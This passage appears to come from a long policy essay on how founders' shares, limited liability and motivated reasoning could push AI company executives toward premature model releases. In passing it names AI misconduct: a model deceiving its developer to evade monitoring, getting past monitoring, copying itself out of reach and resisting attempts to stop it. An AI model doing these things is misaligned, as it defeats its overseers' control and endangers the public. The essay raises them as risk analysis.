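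Longer life creates a different conflict from the one over money. If the new treatments reach everyone, all living people share the gain as well as the risk, and N cancels again, as it does in Jones's model. The executive's interests then resemble those of most people his age, but conflict with those of people not yet born and of young people who can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while comfortable people have more reason to be patient. At least on these grounds, a healthy, wealthy founder in his forties should be in less of a hurry than most people. Bostrom mentions profit and glory as separate reasons some people might want to go faster, and Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do.

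### People who would accept replacement by AI

All these calculations assume that nothing would offset the loss from extinction. Some people in the field see AI as humanity's rightful heir, and they might regard a world of thriving machines as at least partial compensation. For small gains, someone who thinks the machines would make up for half the loss accepts twice the risk, and someone who thinks they would make up for nine tenths accepts ten times the risk. Someone who thinks they would make up for all of it accepts any risk.

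The best-known example is Google co-founder Larry Page. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the disagreement to a meeting in 2015 and gave it as the reason OpenAI exists.

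Musk is not a neutral witness, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and the story presents him as the man who founded OpenAI to protect humanity. But the story fits other accounts of Page's views. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes Page as calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and says he reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". He was then worth about $120 billion. If Page, a very large shareholder, holds these views, the prospect of human extinction would not deter him in the usual way.

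Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has publicly defended succession. In a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin, he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He sounded milder in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that succession is inevitable because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. He said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, but also that some outcomes could be bad and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Someone who holds that view has good reason to oppose a launch that might kill people against their will.

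It is hard to know how common such opinions are. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. The organizer told a former congressman, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. *Why I am not a successionist* gives its author's impression that many people who work on AI safety would also prefer a sufficiently good AI successor to human descendants. We can't tell from a symposium's guest list or one person's impression how many executives think this way.

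Someone who sincerely believes in succession may still not want to die. Musk's story is about Page's view of the end of humanity, and a person can be calm about that in the abstract while taking great care of his own life. If so, the belief removes the concern for other people that would have made him more cautious, and leaves him with the selfish calculation of the executive who accepts a risk of 13 in a million.

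## Harms that the holder of the shares would survive

Someone who does not care whether humanity survives may still want to live, so the risk of extinction gives even him some reason to be careful. He lacks that reason when the harm would fall only on other people, as it would in most decisions about AI safety. A model might help criminals shut down hospitals, help someone make a pathogen that kills thousands of people before doctors contain it, or harm its users.

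Legal definitions of catastrophe include harms far smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

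If an incident killed 51 people chosen at random from the world's population, an executive's chance of being among them would be 1 in 160 million. A pathogen that killed a million people would have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of killing him. The executive with a gamma of 2 would accept a 13-in-a-million risk of death for 10 percent more consumption. For the same gain, he would accept roughly a one-in-ten chance of releasing that pathogen. Conscience or the fear of prison, rather than fear for their own lives, would stop most people long before that.

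### Who pays when an early release goes wrong

Suppose that releasing a model early adds $20 billion to a company's value but brings a 5 percent chance of a disaster. The disaster would cost outsiders $500 billion, after any compensation, and the company $100 billion. An executive who owns 2 percent of the company gains 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million. His expected loss is

0.05 × 0.02 × $100 billion = $100 million,

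so he comes out $300 million ahead. Outsiders expect to lose 5 percent of $500 billion, or $25 billion. The shareholders together expect to gain $15 billion, which leaves the world as a whole $10 billion worse off, ignoring any benefit to customers.

The executive gains on average from the release if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. Everyone together gains only if it is below 3.3 percent, which is $20 billion divided by the $600 billion total loss. Between those two figures, the release benefits him on average but does more harm than good overall.

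The 2 percent is realistic. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, so each founder's roughly 240 million shares are 1.8 percent of the company. The size of the holding does not affect the 20 percent limit, because the holder's gains and losses both change in proportion to it. An employee with $40 million of Anthropic shares at the offer price would own about 0.0036 percent of the company and expect to gain about $540,000 from a release like this one. A larger stake does put more money against the holder's other reasons for waiting, such as guilt or the good opinion of colleagues.

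The result also depends heavily on how much the disaster would cost the company. If customers left and the company lost $500 billion instead of $100 billion, the executive's limit would fall to 4 percent and he would wait. A company that markets itself as the careful one might well lose that much, so the threat to its reputation can sometimes deter him as the law would.

Anthropic's prospectus describes harm to others largely as a risk to the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes its warning that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business". The prospectus also warns that extra safety testing could affect the company's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*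 (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for including little about the risks to everybody else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission isn't evidence of callousness, but the $25 billion in the example would be left out for the same reason.

### Losses that stop at zero

If courts made the company pay for all the harm, the executive's 2 percent would carry an expected loss of $600 million and he would wait. This would deter him only while the company could pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but owe nothing more, however much damage the company does. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that lawyers and economists generally accept that this encourages excessive risk-taking, but conventionally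 regard it as a necessary drawback of raising capital efficiently.

Economists call the difficulty the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that would bring a $30,000 judgment, since he can lose no more than he has. In his model, society wants the level of care x that minimizes

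x + p(x) × L,

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the harm. An injurer who is neutral about risk and whose assets, y, are smaller than L will minimize x + p(x) × y instead, and so take too little care.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain $20 billion from a release that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but even under perfect enforcement the company expects to pay only $10 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. That is less than the $20 billion it gains. If $2 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster to 0.9 percent, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $1 billion in expected payments, so the company would skip the tests.

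Whether the company tests can depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. If a court would count the $2 billion of testing as proper care, the company would test, because it would then avoid the whole $10 billion in liability. Shavell found for this reason that negligence rules give judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, although they don't discourage the dangerous activity itself. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is for a technology that changes every few months.

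Companies seem to respond when the law moves losses onto other people. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up toxic sites that their insolvent subsidiaries had left behind. The ruling changed the law only in regions where lower courts had been stricter, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) could compare plants there with plants elsewhere. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. That increase is hardly reckless, but the managers responsible knew that people would have to live near the waste. The plants did not produce more, but they made fewer process improvements to prevent pollution. The change was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor records of paying their bills.

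### Options and early sales

An option loses less than a share when the price falls, because its holder can decline to use it. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share at $83, the current price, and a gamble has an even chance of raising the price by $20 or lowering it by $40. A shareholder would lose $10 a share on average, but the employee would gain $10 on average, because he either gains $20 or loses nothing.

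Akey and Appel found some evidence that this matters. They divided companies by how much their executives' pay would rise if the share price became more volatile, which measures how option-like the pay is. Pollution rose at companies where this figure was high and did not detectably change where it was low. How strongly pay followed the share price itself made little difference. They urge caution about these comparisons because the plants within each group also differed in other ways.

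If the finding holds, ordinary shares may distort decisions less than options do, which is mildly reassuring about founders and perhaps about Anthropic's existing staff. The staff's options behave almost like shares, because they cost so little to exercise that they would keep losing value until the shares had fallen more than 96 percent from the offer price. This would not be true of new options issued at the current price. Shares also behave like options when a possible disaster would do more damage than the whole company is worth, since their price cannot fall below zero.

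A holder can also avoid the loss by selling before the harm appears. In the example, an executive who sells half his shares after the early release, at a price that takes no account of the danger, keeps his gain but has only half as much left to lose. Releasing then pays for him up to a 40 percent chance of disaster. If he sells a fraction s of his shares, the limit is

20 percent / (1 − s),

which reaches 100 percent when he has sold four fifths. At that point he would not lose money on the release even if he knew the disaster was coming. Insider trading law forbids selling on important information that the public lacks, but it is harder to apply to a vague worry, and the holder may sincerely not expect any harm.

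Anthropic's founders sold too little in the offering for this to affect them much. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out that public trading began at $111.50 and that the shares had fallen to $81.91 by November 24, which did not reduce the founders' proceeds. Staff can sell sooner than the founders. MarketWatch reports that non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. About 1.6 billion shares become free to sell within 76 days, and the remaining restrictions end over the following year. A flaw in a model released this winter could easily take longer than that to cause a disaster, so holders could sell before it happened, as bank executives cashed out large sums before the losses of 2008.

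### How carelessness about small harms could lead to ruin

Survivable harms and extinction mostly call for the same precautions, so an executive who tolerates the first may also weaken protection against the second. A test schedule that is too short to find a flaw useful to fraudsters may also be too short to find one that lets a model escape control. The same security budget protects a model from thieves who intend limited harm and those who intend catastrophe. Employees who learn that reporting a minor incident annoys their managers may hesitate to report a frightening one.

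Suppose one in 10,000 disasters like the one in the example would grow until it killed everyone. The early release then carries a 5-in-a-million risk of extinction, or 41,000 expected deaths across the world's population. Nobody has to accept that risk knowingly, because it comes with a decision the executive made about customers and revenue. It is also smaller than the 13-in-a-million risk he would have accepted anyway.

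The pollution data offer some support for this link. Akey and Appel found that when companies cut back on prevention, pollution increased by similar amounts for chemicals known to damage health and for chemicals without that classification. Managers apparently cut back even on preventing the more dangerous pollution. But the study measured routine pollution, not rare disasters.

Evidence from industrial accidents is mixed on whether smaller harms warn of disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates at its refineries as evidence that the refineries were safe from such explosions. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so their frequency was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Before the loss of the space shuttle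 Challenger, however, smaller failures did give a warning. Engineers had found damage to the seals in its booster rockets after several earlier flights, and in 1986 a failed seal destroyed the shuttle. NASA had kept flying partly because the earlier damage had done no harm.

Small failures seem to be informative about a large one when they share its cause. A model that deceives its developer about a trivial task may therefore be a real warning about loss of control. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement mentioned in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) cost far more, but it is almost no evidence about that risk.

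There is a good argument that survivable harms make ruin less likely, because people react to them. Akey and Appel recount how toxic waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, forced an evacuation in 1978 and led Congress to pass the law on cleanup costs two years later. A serious AI accident could similarly make people more careful than they would have been without one. The argument is strongest when smaller accidents come before larger ones, with enough time between them to learn. It also depends on people finding out about the accidents, and a company has a reason to hide them if they would lower its share price.

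SB 53 only partly deals with that. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The theft of a model, for example, need not qualify if nobody gets hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state might therefore never learn of a warning sign like the damaged seals on Challenger's earlier flights.

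### Making the holder pay

Measures against this kind of bias are meant to bring the executive's 20 percent limit closer to the 3.3 percent that would be best for everyone. The table is for the company in the first example, assumed to be worth $1 trillion, so his 2 percent is worth $20 billion.

| Arrangement | What he loses in the disaster | Release pays for him up to a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| He has sold four fifths of his shares | $0.4 billion | 100% |
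| He has sold half | $1 billion | 40% |
| He must keep them all | $2 billion | 20% |
| The company pays outsiders in full | $12 billion | 3.3% |
| He forfeits his whole stake | $20 billion | 2% |

Liability for the full harm would limit the company's risk-taking by the right amount here, because the company can afford to pay. Akey and Appel cite earlier research linking strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. SB 53 does not create this kind of liability. It penalizes missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, of which the executive's share would be $20,000.

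Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders personally liable for damages the company could not pay. If the $5 trillion disaster left $4 trillion unpaid, a shareholder with 2 percent of the company would owe $80 billion, which even someone with $20 billion could not pay in full.

Compulsory insurance, by contrast, charges companies for the risk in advance. Since 2001 Texas has required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what they can pay themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small companies' environmental record improved substantially and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of Boomhower's work, adds that the small companies that polluted most left the market, while large drillers barely changed. Insurers set premiums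 partly by each driller's safety record, so they evidently thought past violations helped predict future damage.

AI companies are rich enough to resemble the large drillers when the harm is moderate, but a large enough catastrophe would leave them like the small ones. Insurers also have far less information for judging AI companies than they have for drillers. Shavell's model implies that compulsory full coverage produces the right level of care if insurers can observe what a company does, and no care at all if they can't, because the company then pays the same premium however it behaves. Shavell also warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile.

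Anthropic also warned investors that insurers might lack the expertise to cover a catastrophe. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. If an insurer refuses to cover a danger, the company is at least exposed to it, up to the limit of its assets.

Deferral makes executives wait years before they can sell their shares. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer restrictions than usual. Even a ten-year restriction would only bring the executive back to the 20 percent limit, where he would share fully in the shareholders' losses but still ignore losses to everyone else.

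A clawback takes back money that an executive has already received. It can in principle be stronger than liability, as the last row of the table shows, and at 2 percent it would make him slightly too cautious. The clawback that US rules now require of listed companies is much weaker. It applies when a company corrects its accounts, and recovers pay that depended on the wrong figures. A cyberattack that ruined thousands of people would not trigger it, and shares that a founder has owned since the company began are not that kind of pay.

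Boards can also claw back executives' pay. In 2017 Wells Fargo's board announced that it would recover about $75 million from two former executives after employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The practice had gone on for years, and a single case cannot show whether the threat of losing money makes other executives more careful. A very large clawback could also backfire, since an executive who would lose $20 billion if the public traced a disaster to his model would have a strong incentive to hide the connection.

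Shavell's list of remedies also includes prison, which may suit this problem. The executive with a gamma of 2 could lose a billion dollars and live much as before, but ten years in prison would take away a large part of what he has left to enjoy. Prosecutors would have to prove that he personally committed a crime, though, and releasing a model after too little testing may not be one.

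## How money can change what a person believes about the risk

Forfeiture and prison deter an executive only if he thinks a disaster could happen. In the earlier example, an executive who would forfeit his whole stake after a disaster still gained from the early release at any risk below 2 percent. If the true risk is 5 percent and he believes it is 1 percent, he releases the model, and the penalty comes too late to prevent a disaster. Fear of death can fail in the same way, because a person who would never knowingly trade their life for money can still do so by misjudging the odds.

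One common source of such misjudgments is motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that it may help explain why AI developers press on despite the danger. The motives they mention are financial interest, a good opinion of oneself and a desire for power. They don't try to measure the effect. Doing so would be hard because people who already think AI is safe are more likely to take jobs building it, so an AI company's staff might have been just as optimistic before they received shares.

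### How small a bias would be enough

The executive with a gamma of 1 would accept up to a 5.1 percent risk of death to double his consumption. Suppose a neutral judge would put the risk of a new release at 8 percent. The executive should refuse at that risk, but if he lowers his estimate to 5 percent, he goes ahead. That is a reduction of 37.5 percent. The commenter who defended the heads of AI companies doubted that so many people could talk themselves into a slightly larger reduction, 40 percent.

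Reading a single test report too critically could change the executive's decision. Suppose he starts with an estimate of 2 percent that the model is dangerous, then sees a worrying result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. He should raise his estimate to 7.5 percent. If he finds enough fault with the test to treat the result as only two and a half times as likely, he raises it to only 4.9 percent and releases the model.

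He could also spread the bias over several judgments. For a model to kill everyone, it might have to be capable of it, have a reason to do it, get past the company's monitoring, copy itself out of reach and defeat every later attempt to stop it. If he trims each of these five probabilities by a tenth, the 8 percent becomes

0.9⁵ × 8 percent = 4.7 percent.

A colleague who checked any one of the five would find little to object to.

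The executive with a gamma of 2 is much harder to mislead into a fatal gamble. He accepts a risk of only 0.007 percent, so his estimate would have to fall from 8 percent by a factor of more than a thousand. He would have to cut each of the five probabilities to less than a quarter of its proper value, which is more than slight optimism would do. He might still reach a low enough estimate if he came to regard extinction as science fiction, because he would then put the risk at roughly zero without estimating the five probabilities.

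An executive who has publicly put the danger at 10 percent or more cannot reason that way. But he can believe that the total danger is large and that his own next release adds almost nothing to it, and he will seldom see a figure that contradicts this. He may also want influence as well as consumption. In the earlier example, wanting influence raised the risk he accepts to 4.8 percent, and lowering the five probabilities by a tenth is then again enough to bring his estimate within that limit.

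### How people reach the conclusion they want

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of this process in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the belief only if they find one. They go wrong because they consult only part of what they know without noticing. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

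The bias can begin with the evidence a person looks for or remembers. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who read that caffeine was bad for them remembered drinking less of it recently than people who read that it was good for them. The economist Roland Bénabou collected evidence in *Groupthink* (2013) that many more investors look up the value of their portfolios on days when the market is up. An executive might likewise find it easier to remember when warnings about earlier models did not come true.

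People also judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. Heavy coffee drinkers who read a study linking caffeine to disease listed fewer strengths in its methods, and rated those methods less sound, than readers with nothing to fear from it. They could still tell the study's strong parts from its weak ones. They gave the evidence too little weight but did not ignore it, much as the executive treats the worrying test result as two and a half times as likely instead of four.

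Money may also affect whom a person listens to. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong and was the critic in the exchange about the king and his vaccine, suggested that someone at an AI company might talk mostly to people who work on current systems, which have obvious benefits and modest dangers, and avoid the scientists who have thought longest about extinction. Using words like "unrealistic" could also make the danger feel remote. Pace was guessing how such a person would behave and didn't claim to have seen anyone do it.

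Finally, people who like an answer tend to stop looking, while people who dislike it ask for more research. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. If the executive accepts a pass immediately but orders a repeat after a failure, up to three runs in all, a dangerous model gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent,

instead of 20 percent, provided that the errors in different runs are unrelated. He can defend each repeat on its own, because tests do sometimes go wrong.

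### Why a well-paid job can make a danger seem smaller

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed in 1982 that pay could indirectly lead workers to underestimate danger. As FEE, a free-market think tank, summarizes their argument, higher wages attract workers to hazardous jobs. The workers then find it uncomfortable to think that they have chosen a dangerous occupation, so they persuade themselves that it is safe and don't buy safety equipment that would protect them.

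A researcher who joins an AI company for the money may come to need reassurance in the same way. This could happen even if the company paid entirely in cash, so replacing shares with salary would remove only part of the problem.

Surveys of workers give the theory limited support. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with the injury rate in their industry, from 24 percent in the safest industries. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite a similar finding. These surveys show that workers know which jobs are more dangerous, but a logger can know that his work is riskier than sewing and still think it half as risky as it is. Loggers also see colleagues get hurt, whereas AI researchers have never seen a model cause extinction, so they have much less evidence to correct a mistaken belief about the risk.

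In 2005, Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker developed a general theory of the value of comforting beliefs, which they called optimal expectations. People enjoy looking forward to a good future and suffer from dreading a bad one, so a hopeful belief makes them happier now, but it also leads them into worse decisions later. In the theory, people hold the beliefs that best balance the happiness against the harm from those decisions.

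Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, use a version of this idea that gives a simple formula. If the evidence points to a probability p that something bad will happen, the person settles on a lower probability, b, such that

p − b = s × D / (M + 2λ).

D is the harm the person dreads, and s is how much dreading it troubles them. M is the practical loss a wrong belief causes them, and λ (lambda) is how hard it is for them to fool themselves, which is harder when the evidence is clear. In the model, the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. An error of 1 percentage point therefore carries a hundredth of the penalty of a 10-point error but provides a tenth of the comfort, so anyone who feels dread should end up at least a little too optimistic.

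### How denial spreads among colleagues

The commenter doubted that nearly 2,000 people could all be deceiving themselves. His argument would be strong if each of them had judged the danger separately. In Bénabou's model, one person's denial can make denial more attractive to others, even when everyone has seen the same evidence and nobody is copying the others.

In the model, a group works on a joint project and receives news about its prospects. Each member can accept bad news and stop working, or ignore it and carry on. A member's payoff is

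θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where θ (theta) is the value of the project and α (alpha) is the share of the payoff that depends on the member's own effort. Members also feel better or worse today according to the payoff they expect.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and that the bad news lowers θ from 10 to −10, so that further work does harm. A member who ignores the news still expects a payoff of 10. If the others have stopped working, a member who accepts the news expects 0, so denial raises the expected payoff by 10. If the others carry on, a member who accepts the news expects 0.8 × −10 = −8, so denial raises it by 18. Accepting the news is therefore more frightening when the others carry on.

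The effect reverses if the project is merely disappointing. If θ has fallen to 4, colleagues who carry on still bring the realistic member 3.2, and denial improves the outlook by only 6.8. In Bénabou's account, denial is contagious when one member's denial makes the others worse off. Denying a warning that a model will sell badly might not do that, but denying a warning that it could kill everyone plainly does. Giving every employee shares makes denial more contagious, because each one's fortune then depends more on what the others do.

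In the model, beliefs spread from leaders to staff, because a leader's decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect the leader. A chief executive who ignores bad news gives employees more reason to ignore it. Realism spreads in the same way, so an executive who talks openly about extinction, as Dario Amodei has, could make the whole company more realistic. Bénabou also found that a group's members may want to protect dissenters before any bad news arrives and to silence them afterwards. A company that intends to protect people who raise alarms should therefore commit to it before bad news arrives.

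The evidence for collective denial consists mostly of case studies. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied on inquiries into NASA, Enron and the banks, and on findings such as one that managers who packaged mortgages for resale were more likely than outsiders to buy homes at the peak of the bubble. Official inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they leave out companies whose staff ignored similar warnings and turned out to be right. Data on individuals are better. Fund managers traded more actively after a year of beating the market, as if they had gained confidence in their own skill, and their later results suffered. They did not detectably trade less after a bad year.

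### Experiments with lawyers, auditors and electric shocks

Lawyers' forecasts in their own cases tend to favour their clients, but this may be partly because lawyers have some choice over whom they represent, just as AI researchers choose where to work. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by assigning sides at random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a $100,000 lawsuit about a road accident. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for guessing well. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap was more than two thirds of the award. About a third of these pairs failed to settle, although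 delay cost both students money.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and attributed the bias to people evaluating information selectively. An earlier experiment supports this explanation, because students who learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence were much less biased. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) replicated the basic effect with 468 law students from twelve American law schools and found it stronger among those who disliked ambiguity.

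The business students had a stake in their side, because their grades depended on how much money it won or kept. But that stake was tiny compared with a founder's shares, and reading the evidence in their role was enough to bias them. Because this bias is so easy to produce, it probably affects people at AI companies, but it may have little to do with the size of their fortunes.

Professionals are also susceptible. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases that the rules did not settle. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The first group approved 29 percent of the accounts and the second group approved 21 percent. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the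 difference was not statistically significant.

The effect on approvals is modest and comes from a single study, but the circumstances make it more impressive. The employer was imaginary, no money depended on the answer, and the consent form's title mentioned auditor bias. The auditors had also recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

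Moore and his co-authors tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company and gave a public valuation meant to help their side. They also gave a private valuation, which earned them $3 if it was close to an expert panel's estimate. The private valuations were biased too, so the agents apparently believed much of what they had said in public.

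Many other experiments have found little or no wishful thinking. In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found that promising people money if particular events occurred hardly affected how likely they thought the events were. In a later study of World Cup football, people did rate a team as more likely to win if its victory would earn them money. But their estimates rose by about as much for a team that the experimenters had merely called "of special interest". A review of the field that Engelmann and colleagues cite found that wishes affected which outcomes people predicted but not how probable they said those outcomes were.

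Engelmann's group thought these results might be due to a focus on prizes, so they tested threats. In each round, a participant saw a pattern and had to say which of two kinds it was, such as whether its stripes leaned left or right. One kind brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, or of losing money, within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer did not affect the shock or loss, so the best policy was to be accurate.

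Across four experiments with 1,114 people, participants correctly identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of the threatening ones. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third. The effect was greater when the pattern was harder to read. In the experiment with shocks, the gap was about 2 percentage points for easy patterns and 8 for the hardest.

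Paying people more for accuracy mostly didn't help. The researchers multiplied the bonus for a correct answer by as much as 200, from 5 pence to £10. In the first three experiments, people offered the larger bonus took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which gave them time to count. The larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed very little wishful thinking.

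A fifth experiment, with 600 people, helps explain the earlier failures. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence for each bad pattern, while the others started with nothing and gained 50 pence for each good one, so both groups could expect to finish with the same amount. The people facing losses were 14 percentage points less accurate on the bad patterns. Those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points the other way, towards pessimism.

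If this result carries over to AI companies, the prospect of a fortune may distort beliefs less than the fear of losing one. A founder with $20 billion in shares would be more prone to wishful thinking than a new employee who hopes to become rich. Fear of extinction would also encourage wishful thinking, even in someone who owned no shares. But equity could still contribute to it by keeping people in the jobs that make them afraid.

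### Whether the fear of death keeps people accurate

The commenter thought nobody has a better reason to be accurate than a person whose life is at stake. Pace replied that high stakes usually make people more inclined to rationalize. In his view, the outcome depends on how much a person needs to explain away, how easy the explanation is to support, and how strong the pressures are.

The formula partly supports both men. Suppose that s × D is 1, M is 10 and 2λ is 10. The person's estimate is then 1/20, or 5 percentage points, too low. If mistakes become ten times as harmful and nothing else changes, the error shrinks to 1/110, or 0.9 points, as the commenter would expect. But a threat to one's life is also more frightening. If the dread grows tenfold as well, the error becomes 10/110, or 9.1 points, which is larger than the original 5.

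A mistake about the risk also does less harm when the person can do nothing about the danger. An accurate estimate would frighten a junior engineer who cannot stop a release but would do little to help him, so the formula predicts a larger bias for him than for a chief executive with the same worries. This weakens the commenter's argument from the number of people involved, since most of the 2,000 had no power to decide anything.

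The experiments suggest that stakes matter less than either man supposed. In most of them, a larger bonus had no detectable effect on wishful thinking, and increasing the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 had no significant effect either. Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a different model, in which people can fool themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. In this model, high stakes reduce wishful thinking only if they make people look harder and looking harder produces clearer evidence. However, losing £5 is very different from dying, and no ethical experiment could come much closer to that risk.

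Evidence from medical decisions, which do involve death, partly supports Pace. Bénabou reports that many people avoid checkups and refuse HIV tests, even where the tests are anonymous and everyone is insured. HIV is treatable, so a person who avoids the test gives up a real chance of living longer. But many people do take these tests, so fear of bad news evidently doesn't overcome everyone's interest in staying alive.

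According to Kunda's review, people whom a policy would affect read the arguments about it more carefully than others do, and strong arguments persuade them more. But careful readers can still be biased. In a study of proposals to raise the drinking age, the people who cared most thought harder about both sides and found more fault with the side they opposed. An executive who has spent years thinking about extinction may therefore be well informed and still lean towards the answer that lets him continue.

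Pace gave Enron as an example of a large group that was badly wrong, and asked how many of its roughly 25,000 employees had put the chance of fraud and collapse above 10 percent. Enron is not a very good comparison for AI companies, because most of its employees never saw the accounts that would have alarmed them, while employees at AI companies can read about the danger in the newspaper.

The commenter's case is strongest when a danger is clear, quick and familiar. Pace agreed that people would not widely adopt a medicine that killed everyone within a week. The risk of extinction from AI has none of these features. The evidence is ambiguous, the harm may be years away, and nobody could learn from having been wrong.

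A record of safe releases is also less reassuring than it feels. If every release carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, a company would still get through 20 of them safely with a probability of

0.99²⁰ = 82 percent.

Twenty successes barely distinguish a 1 percent risk from no risk, but each one can make the staff feel that the critics were exaggerating. Smaller harms that happen often, such as fraud and cyberattacks, provide much better feedback, so executives are likely to judge them more accurately than the harms that threaten them most.

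Some senior AI staff nevertheless report a great deal of concern. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which counts against the idea that wealth simply makes executives deny the danger. But wealth could still bias other beliefs that matter as much to the decision, such as how much safer his company is than its rivals or how much good a delay would do.

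### Disclosure and independent estimates

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, would do little to correct a sincere mistake. Anthropic's filings have already made its founders' holdings public, so investors and regulators can take them into account when they listen to Amodei, but the disclosure may not have changed what he believes.

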